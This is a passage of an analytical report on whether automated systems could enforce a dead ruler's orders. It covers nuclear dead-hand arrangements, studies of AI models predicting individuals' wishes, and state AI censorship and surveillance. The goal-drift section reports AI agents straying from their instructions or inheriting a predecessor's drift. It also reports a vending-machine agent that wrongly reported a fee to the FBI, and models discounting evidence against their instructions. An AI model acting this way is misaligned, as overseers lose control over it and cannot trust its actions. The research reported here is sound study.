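Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Putin who founded one of the three organisations behind the investigation, reports a more troubling claim in his newsletter article *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026). According to the article, one of Perimeter's developers says modernisation has made it possible to proceed without the final human decision once someone has activated the system in the relevant mode. Podvig's assessment, published three days later, supports the opposite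 view. Construction records showing that a bunker has grown cannot establish whether an officer inside it can still refuse to launch.

If the developer is right, a living person still makes a decision, but earlier. A leader who activates an automatic mode decides before any explosions, on a warning that may be false, whereas an officer in the bunker decides after them, when he knows roughly what has happened. Once the leader is dead, nobody can correct his decision.

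### Orders in envelopes, aircraft and statutes

The United States relied more on people. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Giving subordinates this authority in advance is called pre-delegation, and Blair presumed in 1993 that it was still in force. Thompson adds that from 1961 to 1990 the United States always had an aircraft in the air whose crew could order a launch if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. Unlike the Soviets, the Americans told their enemy about this arrangement.

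In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved pre-delegation, which allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions if they could not reach the president. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy could cancel Eisenhower's standing order but left it in force, which in Hobbes's terms made it his own. If both presidents had been dead, the commanders would still have had to judge whether the conditions applied and whether to fire.

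A president may also be wrong about who can launch. Thompson writes that in 1962 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, ordered code locks for every nuclear weapon, and that Strategic Air Command, irritated by the restriction, set all the codes to strings of zeros. The Defense Department did not find out until 1977. The Air Force has since denied using such a code for its Minuteman missiles. If the story is true, it supports the worry about secret keys in the invented case.

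Britain's arrangement is closest to a personal will. A new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, and the letter goes into a safe on board. The commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may reportedly tell him to retaliate, not retaliate, use his own judgement or put himself under an ally's command.

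The prime minister can replace these letters while in office, although a letter on a submarine at sea can't be replaced until the submarine returns. When he leaves office, officials destroy them unopened and his successor writes new ones, so the orders expire with his authority, much as Jefferson thought laws should. They have force after the prime minister's death only if nobody is left to replace him. Even then, a human commander has to carry them out, and he makes the decision himself if the letter tells him to use his own judgement.

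A North Korean law from September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system for the country's nuclear weapons. The strike would follow a plan decided in advance. A 2013 law had allowed the use of nuclear weapons only on the supreme commander's final order.

"Automatically" may mean only that officers must launch without waiting for permission, not that a machine fires the missiles. That would be a form of pre-delegation. The condition is also broader than Perimeter's, because a command system may be in danger long before anyone has destroyed it. An officer might have to decide whether a conventional air raid near a headquarters counts as such a danger.

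The 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces, so he can presumably revise the plan freely while he lives. North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in 2023, and its 2026 constitution strengthened his control further. This concentration of power makes the instructions he leaves more important, because nobody else has a clear right to change them after his death. The law's main purpose is probably to deter the United States and South Korea from trying to kill him, which only requires them to believe that the instructions would be carried out.

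| Arrangement | Who can revise the order while the leadership survives | What anyone can decide afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with duty officers | The leaders or the General Staff, while in contact | The officers can launch or refuse |
| Perimeter's rejected automatic design | Whoever can send the order to stop in time | Nothing |
| American pre-delegation | The president, including a new one | Commanders judge the situation and can refuse |
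| British letters | The prime minister, including a new one | The submarine's commander follows the letter or disobeys it |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Kim Jong Un | Unknown |

Iran's advance instructions in March 2026 belonged to the same family, with conventional missiles and many more commanders.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 the American nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" on the website War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between warning and impact, until a president might not have time to understand an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system with predetermined responses that could detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces.

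A system meant to overcome a short warning time would go further than Perimeter, whose conditions include explosions on Soviet soil and silence from the General Staff. It would have to act before the missiles landed, on less certain evidence and while the president was probably still alive. It would therefore replace a leader who was alive but too slow to respond, as well as one who was dead.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, rejected the idea the following month. He said that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that he made an exception for nuclear command and control.

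There are good arguments against relying on a machine to recognise the start of a nuclear war. Developers cannot train or test a system on real nuclear wars, because there has never been an exchange of nuclear strikes. An enemy, or a third country, might try to deceive the sensors. The United States also keeps missile submarines hidden at sea, which could retaliate hours or days after an attack, so a president does not have to answer within minutes to deter one. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that surviving submarines are of little use if nobody is alive to give them orders. That is a real problem, but pre-delegation and airborne command posts address it while leaving the judgement to people.

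False alarms are the most familiar objection. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was wrong. Designers of such systems have not always valued human judgment. According to Ryabikhin, the Soviet satellite warning system was originally going to have a visual channel alongside the automatic one, so that an operator could help assess the situation, but the designers later removed it. The chief designers argued that highly qualified professionals had written the algorithm and tested it repeatedly, whereas an operator had less training and might be affected by his emotions.

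### Promises of human control

Several nuclear states have since promised to keep people in charge. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join any of these statements.

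As of 2026, these are still political promises, and no inspectors check them. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but most nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained.

The promises are also vague about when a human has to decide. A British letter of last resort seems to satisfy them, because one person wrote the order and another carries it out. A bunker in which officers can refuse to launch seems to satisfy them too. The promises are much less clear about a system that a leader activates during a crisis and that can then launch without anyone else. Its defenders could count the activation as the human decision, but critics could object that nobody decided at the time of launch.

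AI can also influence a launch without making the decision. Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* describes a group of scholars who think that AI is already part of nuclear command systems in some form, and that the useful questions are where, to what extent and at what risk. A president with eight minutes to decide and a screen that shows an attack with 97% confidence is formally in control, but would find it very hard to disagree with the screen.

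### One order is not a government

Even a fully automatic Perimeter would differ from the invented apparatus in what happens if nobody acts. Perimeter lies dormant and launches no missiles unless a living person switches it on, and it then shuts down if the General Staff is still in contact and no further signs of attack appear. The apparatus is already working when the ruler has his stroke and continues until a living person stops it, so the dockers go to prison if nobody intervenes.

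The conditions for triggering a nuclear system are also much easier to define. Seismic and radiation sensors can be wrong, but engineers can specify in advance what reading should count as a nuclear explosion. No similar rule can identify which of ten thousand messages is an attempt to organise a labour strike. That requires a system that can interpret language, and its interpretations could gradually amount to new policy.

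Perimeter also has only one task, which ends when its command rockets finish broadcasting, perhaps an hour after the attack. The survivors would still need somebody to ration food, arrange a ceasefire and tell the submarines still at sea whether to hold their fire. The country would have no government until living people formed one.

A dictator might be less cautious about automating his police than the Soviet military was about automating nuclear retaliation. Soviet generals wanted certain retaliation more than almost anything else, but they still seem to have rejected full automation because a mistake could have destroyed their country within the hour. A false arrest poses no such danger to a ruler. He could tolerate thousands of them, so he might let a machine run his police even if it was too unreliable to control nuclear weapons.

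## Experiments on whether AI can predict a person's wishes and keep to instructions

An automated police force could become useless to a dead ruler if it misjudged what he would have wanted in a case he never considered, or if it gradually stopped following his instructions. Researchers have tested language models for both faults, mostly in separate experiments and always with people much less powerful than a dictator. The oldest evidence on misjudging a person's wishes comes from hospitals, where doctors often treat patients who can no longer say what they want.

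### How well relatives do

When a patient loses capacity, most American states tell doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. To measure how well surrogates predict this, researchers ask someone who still has capacity to imagine an illness, such as a long coma with little chance of waking, and say whether she would want doctors to restart her heart. They separately ask a surrogate, such as her husband, to predict her answer.

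In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of this kind, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than relatives assigned by legal default, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

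A coin would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but a coin is too easy a rival, because most people want much the same things. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried a crude rule taken from opinion polls. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. The rule uses no information about the patient as an individual. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, it was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

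So the invented ruler's wife may be a poor authority on his wishes even if she is honest. A stranger who knew how most autocrats respond to strikes might predict his decisions about as well as she could.

All these figures come from people who were well enough to answer. Shalowitz and colleagues would have preferred to compare surrogates' decisions with what patients want while incapacitated, but nobody can find that out. They suspect that real surrogates, who are frightened and grieving, do worse than those in the studies.

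### A model of one patient

A rule based on polls mispredicts the wishes of people with unusual views. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a language model of a single patient. Developers would fine-tune a general model, which means training it further, on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires. Patients could also work through hard choices in advance, to bring out values they might struggle to put into words.

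If the patient later fell into a coma, his family and doctors could ask the model which treatment he would want, how strongly he would want it, and how he would want others to make the decision. The last question also matters for a ruler, who might have preferred to leave a decision to his son, even if the son decided badly and a machine could correctly predict what the ruler would have chosen.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a predictor is no use whether or not the patient's papers show what he wanted. If they do, his family should read them directly, because fine-tuning discards the date of a remark, whom he was talking to and whether he was joking. If they don't, the model will still answer in a style like the patient's, but the content will come from patterns in the general population. The family cannot tell from the answer whether it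 reflects his papers or those patterns. Marchegiani would instead build software that searches the papers, displays the relevant passages word for word with their dates, and leaves the family and doctors to interpret them.

This is a good proposal for a hospital because someone is there to interpret. In the invented country, the apparatus could retrieve every letter the ruler wrote about strikes. But if nobody can revise its orders, it would still have to decide by itself what the letters imply about a strike he never imagined.

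Earp and colleagues also worry that people will trust a model because its predictions sound confident, and suggest that it should report how uncertain they are. In a hospital, when a prediction is very uncertain, the decision can be left to the family. A system with no living principal has nobody to refer the question to, so it has to choose between acting on a weak guess and doing nothing, even in an emergency such as a flood.

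Critics have asked how anyone could check the predictions. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that nobody can do so for certain. The patient cannot confirm a prediction while he is incapacitated, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed what he would say. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives' predictions have the same defect. They think the fair test is whether the model or the relatives better predict how people who can still answer respond to hypothetical cases.

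That reply is persuasive for medicine, where the usual aim is to do what the patient would have wanted and the alternative to the AI's guess is another person's. It is weaker for a country, where the alternative is a living government that need not follow the dead ruler's wishes.

### Trials of simpler predictors

By April 2026 Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, but others had tried simpler predictors. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time, and even the one that used only demographic data did better than the participants' own partners. The result is therefore better evidence that statistics can predict such a choice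 than that knowing someone personally helps.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether the language model GPT-4 could learn one person's preferences from examples. They created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real cancer survivors. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on daily life and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. When they varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

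The proposal that an institution could question a ruler about thousands of hypothetical cases assumes that more answers keep improving the model. The early plateau is evidence against this, although GPT-4 is now an old model and the experiment covered only a narrow subject, the choice between two cancer drugs.

Language models do not always use the examples they are given. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models saw 20 of a person's choices about which patient should receive a donated kidney, but predicted the person's other choices hardly any better than without the examples. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82% accuracy when the person had to choose, so the examples contained useful information that the language models missed.

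The highest score comes from the smallest trial, reported in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people each trained an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them, and the trial compared each person's decisions with their agent's in five scenarios. They agreed 86.7% of the time, which corresponds to 65 of 75 decisions, so five different answers would have moved the figure by almost seven points.

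A correct record can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their minds about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. A model trained on their earlier statements would have had no evidence of the change.

### A thousand interviews

A ruler's apparatus would need to predict his views on many subjects besides one medical decision. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate the attitudes of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions on social issues. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. A language model then received one person's material, without the answers it had to predict, and tried to answer as that person.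 The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

The study became famous for reporting that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. A revised version from November 2026 uses a newer model and reports the raw scores, from which the last two columns below are calculated.

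| How the prediction was made | Answers right | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the way from the commonest answer to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | Below zero |
| The commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model given interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
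| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column, which researchers call a normalised score, divides by people's own consistency. This seems fair, because no model can foresee an answer that a person picks on a whim. But a program that gives everybody the most common answer scores 75% on this scale without knowing anything about them, so the last column counts 75% as zero. By that measure, the best simulation got two thirds of the way from 75% to 100%, which is a real achievement but sounds much less like a copy of a person than 92% does.

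The two-hour interview and the surveys did not improve the model's predictions in the economic games, which involved real money. Its average error was 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.29 when it also had the interview and surveys, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. A ruler's decisions also have real stakes, so this failure may matter more for him than the success with opinion questions.

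### Digital twins in unfamiliar studies

Many researchers use the term digital twin for a language model given enough information about a real person to imitate him. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset for building twins from the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. In the first test, the twins were right about 72% of the time, or 88% after normalisation.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a team that also included Olivier Toubia, then gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and politics, and compared 164 kinds of response with those of the twins. They scored accuracy by distance:

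accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, they differ by 1 out of a possible 6, so accuracy is about 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which was not significantly worse than the twins. By this measure, giving the twins hundreds of further answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences added almost nothing.

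The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. For each question, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated. It averaged 0.20, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. With demographic facts alone, it was about 0.15.

Correlations can look much higher if researchers calculate them across questions for each person, as Park and colleagues did in the version that Peng and colleagues discuss. Suppose someone asks a hundred dictators whether they would punish a failed coup and whether they would ban chess clubs. Nearly all would say yes to the first and no to the second. A program with no information about any particular dictator could predict both answers for nearly all of them and earn a high correlation across the two questions. But it could not predict which of the hundred might pardon the plotters,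 and the invented apparatus would need to make that kind of prediction about its ruler.

### What the models miss

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out how much of a person's answer such models really predict. They divide each answer into four parts:

answer = everyone's average + the person's general tendency + his particular view of this question + noise

A man may have a general tendency to be more suspicious than most people and still hold the particular view that his brother-in-law can be trusted completely. Noise is any change in his answer when he is asked the same question again.

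Ahn and colleagues separated people's general tendencies, particular views and noise by using questions that people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset had answered twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average across everyone, they attributed 6.4% of the remaining variation to general tendencies, 54.8% to particular views and 38.8% to noise. The language model recovered about a tenth of the variation in particular views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it, so much of what the model missed was predictable.

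In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the average of the other participants' answers predicted a person's answers better than the language model did. Giving the model richer descriptions of the person helped only a little. Fine-tuning it on human answers made its predictions vary more realistically from person to person, but they matched each person's own answers less well.

The models recovered almost a quarter of the variation in particular views on questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on the other questions. The policy result is more encouraging for a ruler's apparatus, which would have to predict the ruler's views on policy. However, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for their twins on political subjects than on others.

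These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose best simulations beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since Park and colleagues counted exact matches while most of the twin studies measured distance. Park and colleagues also used a newer model. But the most likely explanation is that their interviews covered subjects close to those in the General Social Survey, even after they had removed overlapping questions, whereas the twins were tested on studies that had little to do with anything in their files. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, also found that even when the average error was low, the predictions were often close to what people in general would answer.

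Prediction therefore seems to work best when the new question resembles an old one. If so, the AI system would predict well for another dock strike and badly for a currency collapse, but only the collapse really requires a guess about what the ruler would have wanted.

### From survey answers to decrees

A dictator is also an unusual person, and models tend to portray people as more ordinary than they are. In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 comparisons, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' did. The twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views than for those at the extremes. They also tended to rate people as fairer and more trustworthy than the humans did. A model that leaned towards the average patient, or even the average ruler, would have been unlikely to predict that Stalin would have his own doctor arrested for advising him to rest.

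A model of a famous ruler is also hard to test, since it might "predict" his past decisions from history books in its training data. Peng and colleagues' twins reproduced a well-known psychological effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the training data included descriptions of the classic version. A valid test of a ruler's model would have to use decisions that were never published.

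The ruler's papers may not contain his real opinions either. Other people probably wrote his speeches, and he may have announced policies he disliked because the army wanted them. Patients have fewer reasons to mislead their doctors, and the participants in these surveys had no such political reasons to hide their views.

Errors also accumulate. If a model is right 73% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 4% chance of getting ten decisions in a row right. At 90% accuracy, the chance is about 35%. Some mistakes would be trivial and others might cancel out, but policies build on one another, so an early mistake about whom to treat as an enemy could affect everything the apparatus did afterwards.

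A ruler could measure some of this while he was alive. He could decide a thousand invented cases, give the model 800 of the decisions, and test how well it predicted the other 200. He could decide the same cases again a month later to see how often his answers changed. The American participants changed their answers to about a fifth of the questions after two weeks. This would give him a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on cases like those on his list, but not on events that neither he nor his advisers had thought of, and nobody could ask him about those after his death.

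### Keeping to a goal

An AI system that is bad at predicting a person's wishes might still carry out that person's written orders for years. Whether it does depends partly on goal drift, which Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions.

Arike and colleagues had agents manage investments in a simulated stock market. Each agent received a goal at the start of a run, and the experimenters then tried to draw it away from that goal. In some runs the surroundings suggested a competing goal, sometimes with deliberate pressure to adopt it. In others the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to the original one, and the experimenters tested whether it would go back. The equivalent in the invented country would be an apparatus that raises money to pay for the ruler's police and then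 keeps raising money for its own sake. Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each agent's choices with those of an agent that had not been exposed to these influences.

All the models drifted from their goals to some extent, some much more than others. They drifted more in long runs that required them to adapt or under deliberate pressure. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (very roughly 75,000 words) in the hardest setting.

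Arike and colleagues traced part of the drift to pattern-matching. As a run grew longer, the agents became more likely to repeat what was already in their context. After an agent has bought the same kind of share forty times, its context can contain forty examples of buying it and only one instruction to do something else. The frequent resets proposed for preserving a dead ruler's programme should reduce this kind of drift, because they clear away the examples.

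*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models. They mostly kept to their goals under direct pressure, but often drifted when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

A ruler's apparatus would face this problem whenever it replaced an old system with a better one. The new system would need the old one's files to know who had been arrested and why, but those files would also contain many examples of the old system's behavior. If the old system had begun reporting people who merely complained about their wages, the new one might treat that as normal practice.

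Much longer runs have failed in other ways. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, an agent manages a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Runs could exceed 20 million tokens, and even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically. One agent wrongly concluded that its business had closed, then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. It had kept reasoning from a factual mistake that nobody corrected, rather than acquiring a new goal. Agents have become much better at long tasks since early 2025, but an undetected mistake like this would be just as dangerous in a better agent with more power.

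These runs were also short by a government's standards. If the invented apparatus read ten thousand messages a day, at 50 tokens each, it would get through 100,000 tokens in under five hours and 20 million in forty days. It could divide the work among many short-lived copies, as existing systems often do, but something would still have to coordinate the copies and keep a record of what they had done.

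### When the order no longer fits

An experiment on goal drift treats the original instruction as correct for the whole run, so an agent that sensibly gave up an obsolete order would score worse than one that carried it out to the end. This is reasonable in a simulation lasting a few hours, where the person who set the goal presumably still wants it. But a perfect score does not show that an agent would serve a dead ruler well.

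A related weakness has appeared outside such simulations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic found that some of its models had discounted evidence that their instructions described their situation inaccurately. A ruler's last orders would describe the country less accurately each year.

An AI system ordered to delete a banned movement's posts may serve the ruler better by leaving up the movement's flood warnings, even though an experiment on keeping to instructions would count this as drift. The abilities that the two kinds of experiment measure can therefore conflict, since an agent trained to resist every reason to depart from its instructions will also resist the good ones.

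The better approach for the ruler could depend on how long he has been dead. Suppose his order gives the result he would want in every case on the day he dies, and the share of such cases then falls by 10% a year. After three years, an apparatus that follows the letter of the order would get 73% of cases right, about the same as the best simulations in Park and colleagues' study. After that, a preference model that stayed at 73% would do better. If the model's accuracy also fell by 5% a year as its record aged, following the letter would remain better for nearly six years.

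These rates are invented, and a score on survey questions may not carry over to decrees. But the example suggests that a ruler should forbid the apparatus to interpret his orders if he wants them to last a few months, and has little choice but to allow it if he wants them to last for decades.

Once the apparatus is allowed to interpret its orders, drift becomes very hard to detect. Suppose that in the fourth year it stops reporting dock workers who plan strikes. It may have correctly inferred that the ruler feared strikes only because a foreign power was paying for them, and that the payments have ended. Or it may have adopted some of the dockers' complaints after reading them for four years. An observer would see the same behavior in either case, and the apparatus might give the same explanation.

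Experimenters could approximate the ruler's case with living volunteers, who would write standing orders for an agent that handles their money or correspondence and then lose contact with it for six months. When they returned, the volunteers would say what they would have wanted in each situation that had come up, before seeing what the agent had done. The experimenters could then count how often the agent followed the order, how often it did what the volunteer wanted, and how often the two conflicted. They could also tell some agents that the volunteer had died, to see whether they would stop, look for a successor or carry on.

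## AI that states use now and the rules developers set for it

Several governments already use AI to delete posts and to pick out people for the police to stop. These systems are much narrower than the report's hypothetical one, and people still carry out some of the steps. How long enforcement could continue after a ruler's death depends largely on which steps people carry out.

### Censors and prosecutors in China

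Chinese law makes online platforms responsible for policing what their users post, so companies do much of the censoring themselves. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examines the companies' software and more than 100 job advertisements for human censors. The software scans posts for banned words and images and deletes clear violations within seconds. It sends doubtful cases, such as satire and coded language, to human reviewers, most of whom earn between $420 and $840 a month. The reviewers' decisions help train the software to recognize new slang.

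The Communist Party decides what is forbidden and often moves the limits. Employers therefore look for reviewers with "political acumen", who can tell when a story is about to become sensitive. Ryan and colleagues expect future software to need less help from reviewers.

If the party's leaders stopped giving instructions, the companies would still have reason to fear penalties, so they would keep deleting posts. But their software would gradually miss more. If it catches 95% of banned posts now, and each month users replace a tenth of their coded terms with ones it does not recognise, then without updates it would catch only about half after six months. Reviewers could prevent much of this decline without new orders, but they would not know the party's position on a new event, such as a leader's unexplained absence. They would probably delete too much, since a company is more likely to be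 punished for leaving a post up than for removing it.

AI also advises prosecutors. Shanghai's 206 System, which the company iFlyTek developed, combines records from the police, prosecutors and courts. It uses more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, to help officials decide whether to arrest the suspect or grant bail. In 2023 the city's prosecutors began training language models on over 200,000 legal documents. Their case-handling system now recommends whether to prosecute and whether to seek a prison sentence. According to Ryan and colleagues, a prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the model recommends has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official.

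A person still makes each decision, and China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would never make rulings. But prosecutors have to fill in a form only when they disagree with the model. If the model had been trained on cases decided under a dead ruler, following his standards would be easier than departing from them, because prosecutors would have to justify every exception. This would slow a change of policy but not prevent it, since living officials could abolish the form or retrain the model.

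Human involvement can also fail as a safeguard if the person isn't really deciding anything. In Xinjiang, a surveillance platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and police making arrests had orders to follow it without question.

Issuing minor fines may be the closest states come to enforcing the law with no person involved. A procurement document for part of Shanghai's Pudong district calls for cameras and drones to find illegally parked cars and street sellers and to "intelligently enforce the law". Ryan and colleagues could not establish what this means in practice, but they think the system might identify a car's owner and issue a fine electronically.

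### Face recognition in Moscow

Moscow had around 230,000 surveillance cameras in 2024, a third of them linked to face recognition, according to *Surveillance of the population*, a report by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). Russian police have used camera footage to identify and detain protesters and the journalists covering them. They also detained several people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in March 2024. By August 2023 the human rights project OVD-Info (2023) knew of at least 595 cases in which the authorities had used face recognition against dissenters, including 141 in which police detained someone as a precaution.

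The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Drafts* (2025) reports a rights group's account of what happens when a man challenges his draft order in court. According to the group, the local enlistment office flags him in government databases as if he were a draft dodger. When a camera recognises him, the police can detain him and take him to a conscription centre. Police caught the group's client, a 19-year-old, in the metro, and about 20 other young men were reportedly at the centre in similar circumstances.

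The software only flags people. An official has to add each name to the list, and an officer has to make the arrest. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Camera shy* (2025) reports that police are on duty at every metro station. A name presumably stays on the list until someone removes it, so each entry is a small standing order, and the officer who carries it out may know nothing about it. The journalist Pyotr Ivanov, whom police stopped in the metro in 2022, told the press freedom group IPI that the officers did not know why they were detaining him, only that the system had flagged him. Officers who work like this would have no particular reason to notice if the person who wanted the arrest had died.

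Russia now uses the facial recognition system on a large scale. In August 2026 Moscow's mayor credited it with catching more than 30,000 criminals, according to state-run Vesti's report *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. If no new orders came from the Kremlin, people already on the lists could remain at risk for years, because faces change slowly. A new critic would be safe from the cameras until an official listed him. Enlistment offices seem able to add people on their own, so the lists would probably keep growing.

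### Dress rules in Iran

Iran combines cameras with informers to enforce the rule that women must cover their hair. Dawn's *Iran using tech to enforce women's dress code, claims UN report* describes face recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran and cameras on major roads used to find women with uncovered hair. A police app called Nazer lets officers and vetted members of the public report a woman in a car for breaking the rule. The app can then alert the police and text a warning to the car's owner.

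People impose the heavier penalties. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) records that the authorities impounded some women's cars and, between June and October 2025, closed at least 50 cafés, restaurants and other businesses for serving women without the hijab. In October 2025 a Tehran official announced squads of 80,000 trained volunteers to monitor compliance. Unlike a camera at a university gate, a volunteer can choose to ignore a violation.

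By March 2026 the president had still not signed a stricter hijab law, which kept it from taking effect, but enforcement continued under the existing rules. A dead ruler's policies could likewise stay in force through inertia, even where living people have full legal power to change them.

### How long enforcement would run

| Use | What the software does | What people still do | Who can change the rules | What would happen without new orders |
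|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship in China | Finds, demotes and deletes posts | Judge doubtful posts and update the software | The party and regulators | Old bans would continue, with more gaps over time |
| Prosecutions in Shanghai | Recommends charges and sentences | Prosecute and try the case | The party, senior prosecutors and courts | Past practice would continue while staff kept working |
| Face recognition in Moscow | Matches faces with lists | Add names and make arrests | Several government agencies | People on the lists would remain at risk |
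| Dress rules in Iran | Finds some women and sends warnings | Report women, impound cars and close businesses | Parliament, the president, courts and police | Warnings would continue, and penalties would depend on local officials |

All four would probably survive a ruler's death for months at least, because the staff already have their instructions and expect to be paid. A police force that relied on paper files and informers would keep working for the same reason. The first thing to stop them might be a lack of money, because someone has to approve the next budget and pay the contractors. A subsidiary of iFlyTek, for example, was still maintaining the 206 System six years after its launch.

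If the staff stopped work as well, three of the four would mostly end within days. Moscow's cameras would keep recognising faces, but nobody would make arrests. Censorship would last longer, because the software can both find and delete posts. It could plausibly run for weeks or months, until it developed a serious fault or its electricity was cut off over unpaid bills.

In every case, living people can change the rules, and there is no evidence that any of these systems would refuse a successor's instructions. These systems show that a state can automate parts of the invented ruler's programme, especially the censorship and the search for suspects, but not yet that it can do without the police, as some writers expect future AI to allow.

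### The president's New Year message

The other current use of AI that bears on absent rulers is imitating them. In October 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, fell ill on a visit to Saudi Arabia. His office attributed the illness to severe fatigue, and the vice-president did not publicly say it was a stroke until December. Meanwhile the Constitutional Court gave itself a way to authorise the vice-president to chair the cabinet, so living people could run Gabon without imitating Bongo.

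At the New Year, Gabon's government released a short video of President Bongo addressing the nation from Morocco, where he was recovering. He blinked little, his face was stiff and he barely moved one arm. Some Gabonese suspected that he was dead and that the video showed a double or was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. On 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station and called on people to rise up. Their leader said the message had reinforced doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job. Loyal troops ended the coup attempt within hours.

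A leading forensics expert at first thought something was wrong with the video. Later technical checks found no evidence of a deepfake, and a stroke could explain how Bongo looked and spoke. Such checks can miss a good fake, but Bongo returned to Gabon and appeared in public that year. He remained president until a coup removed him in August 2023.

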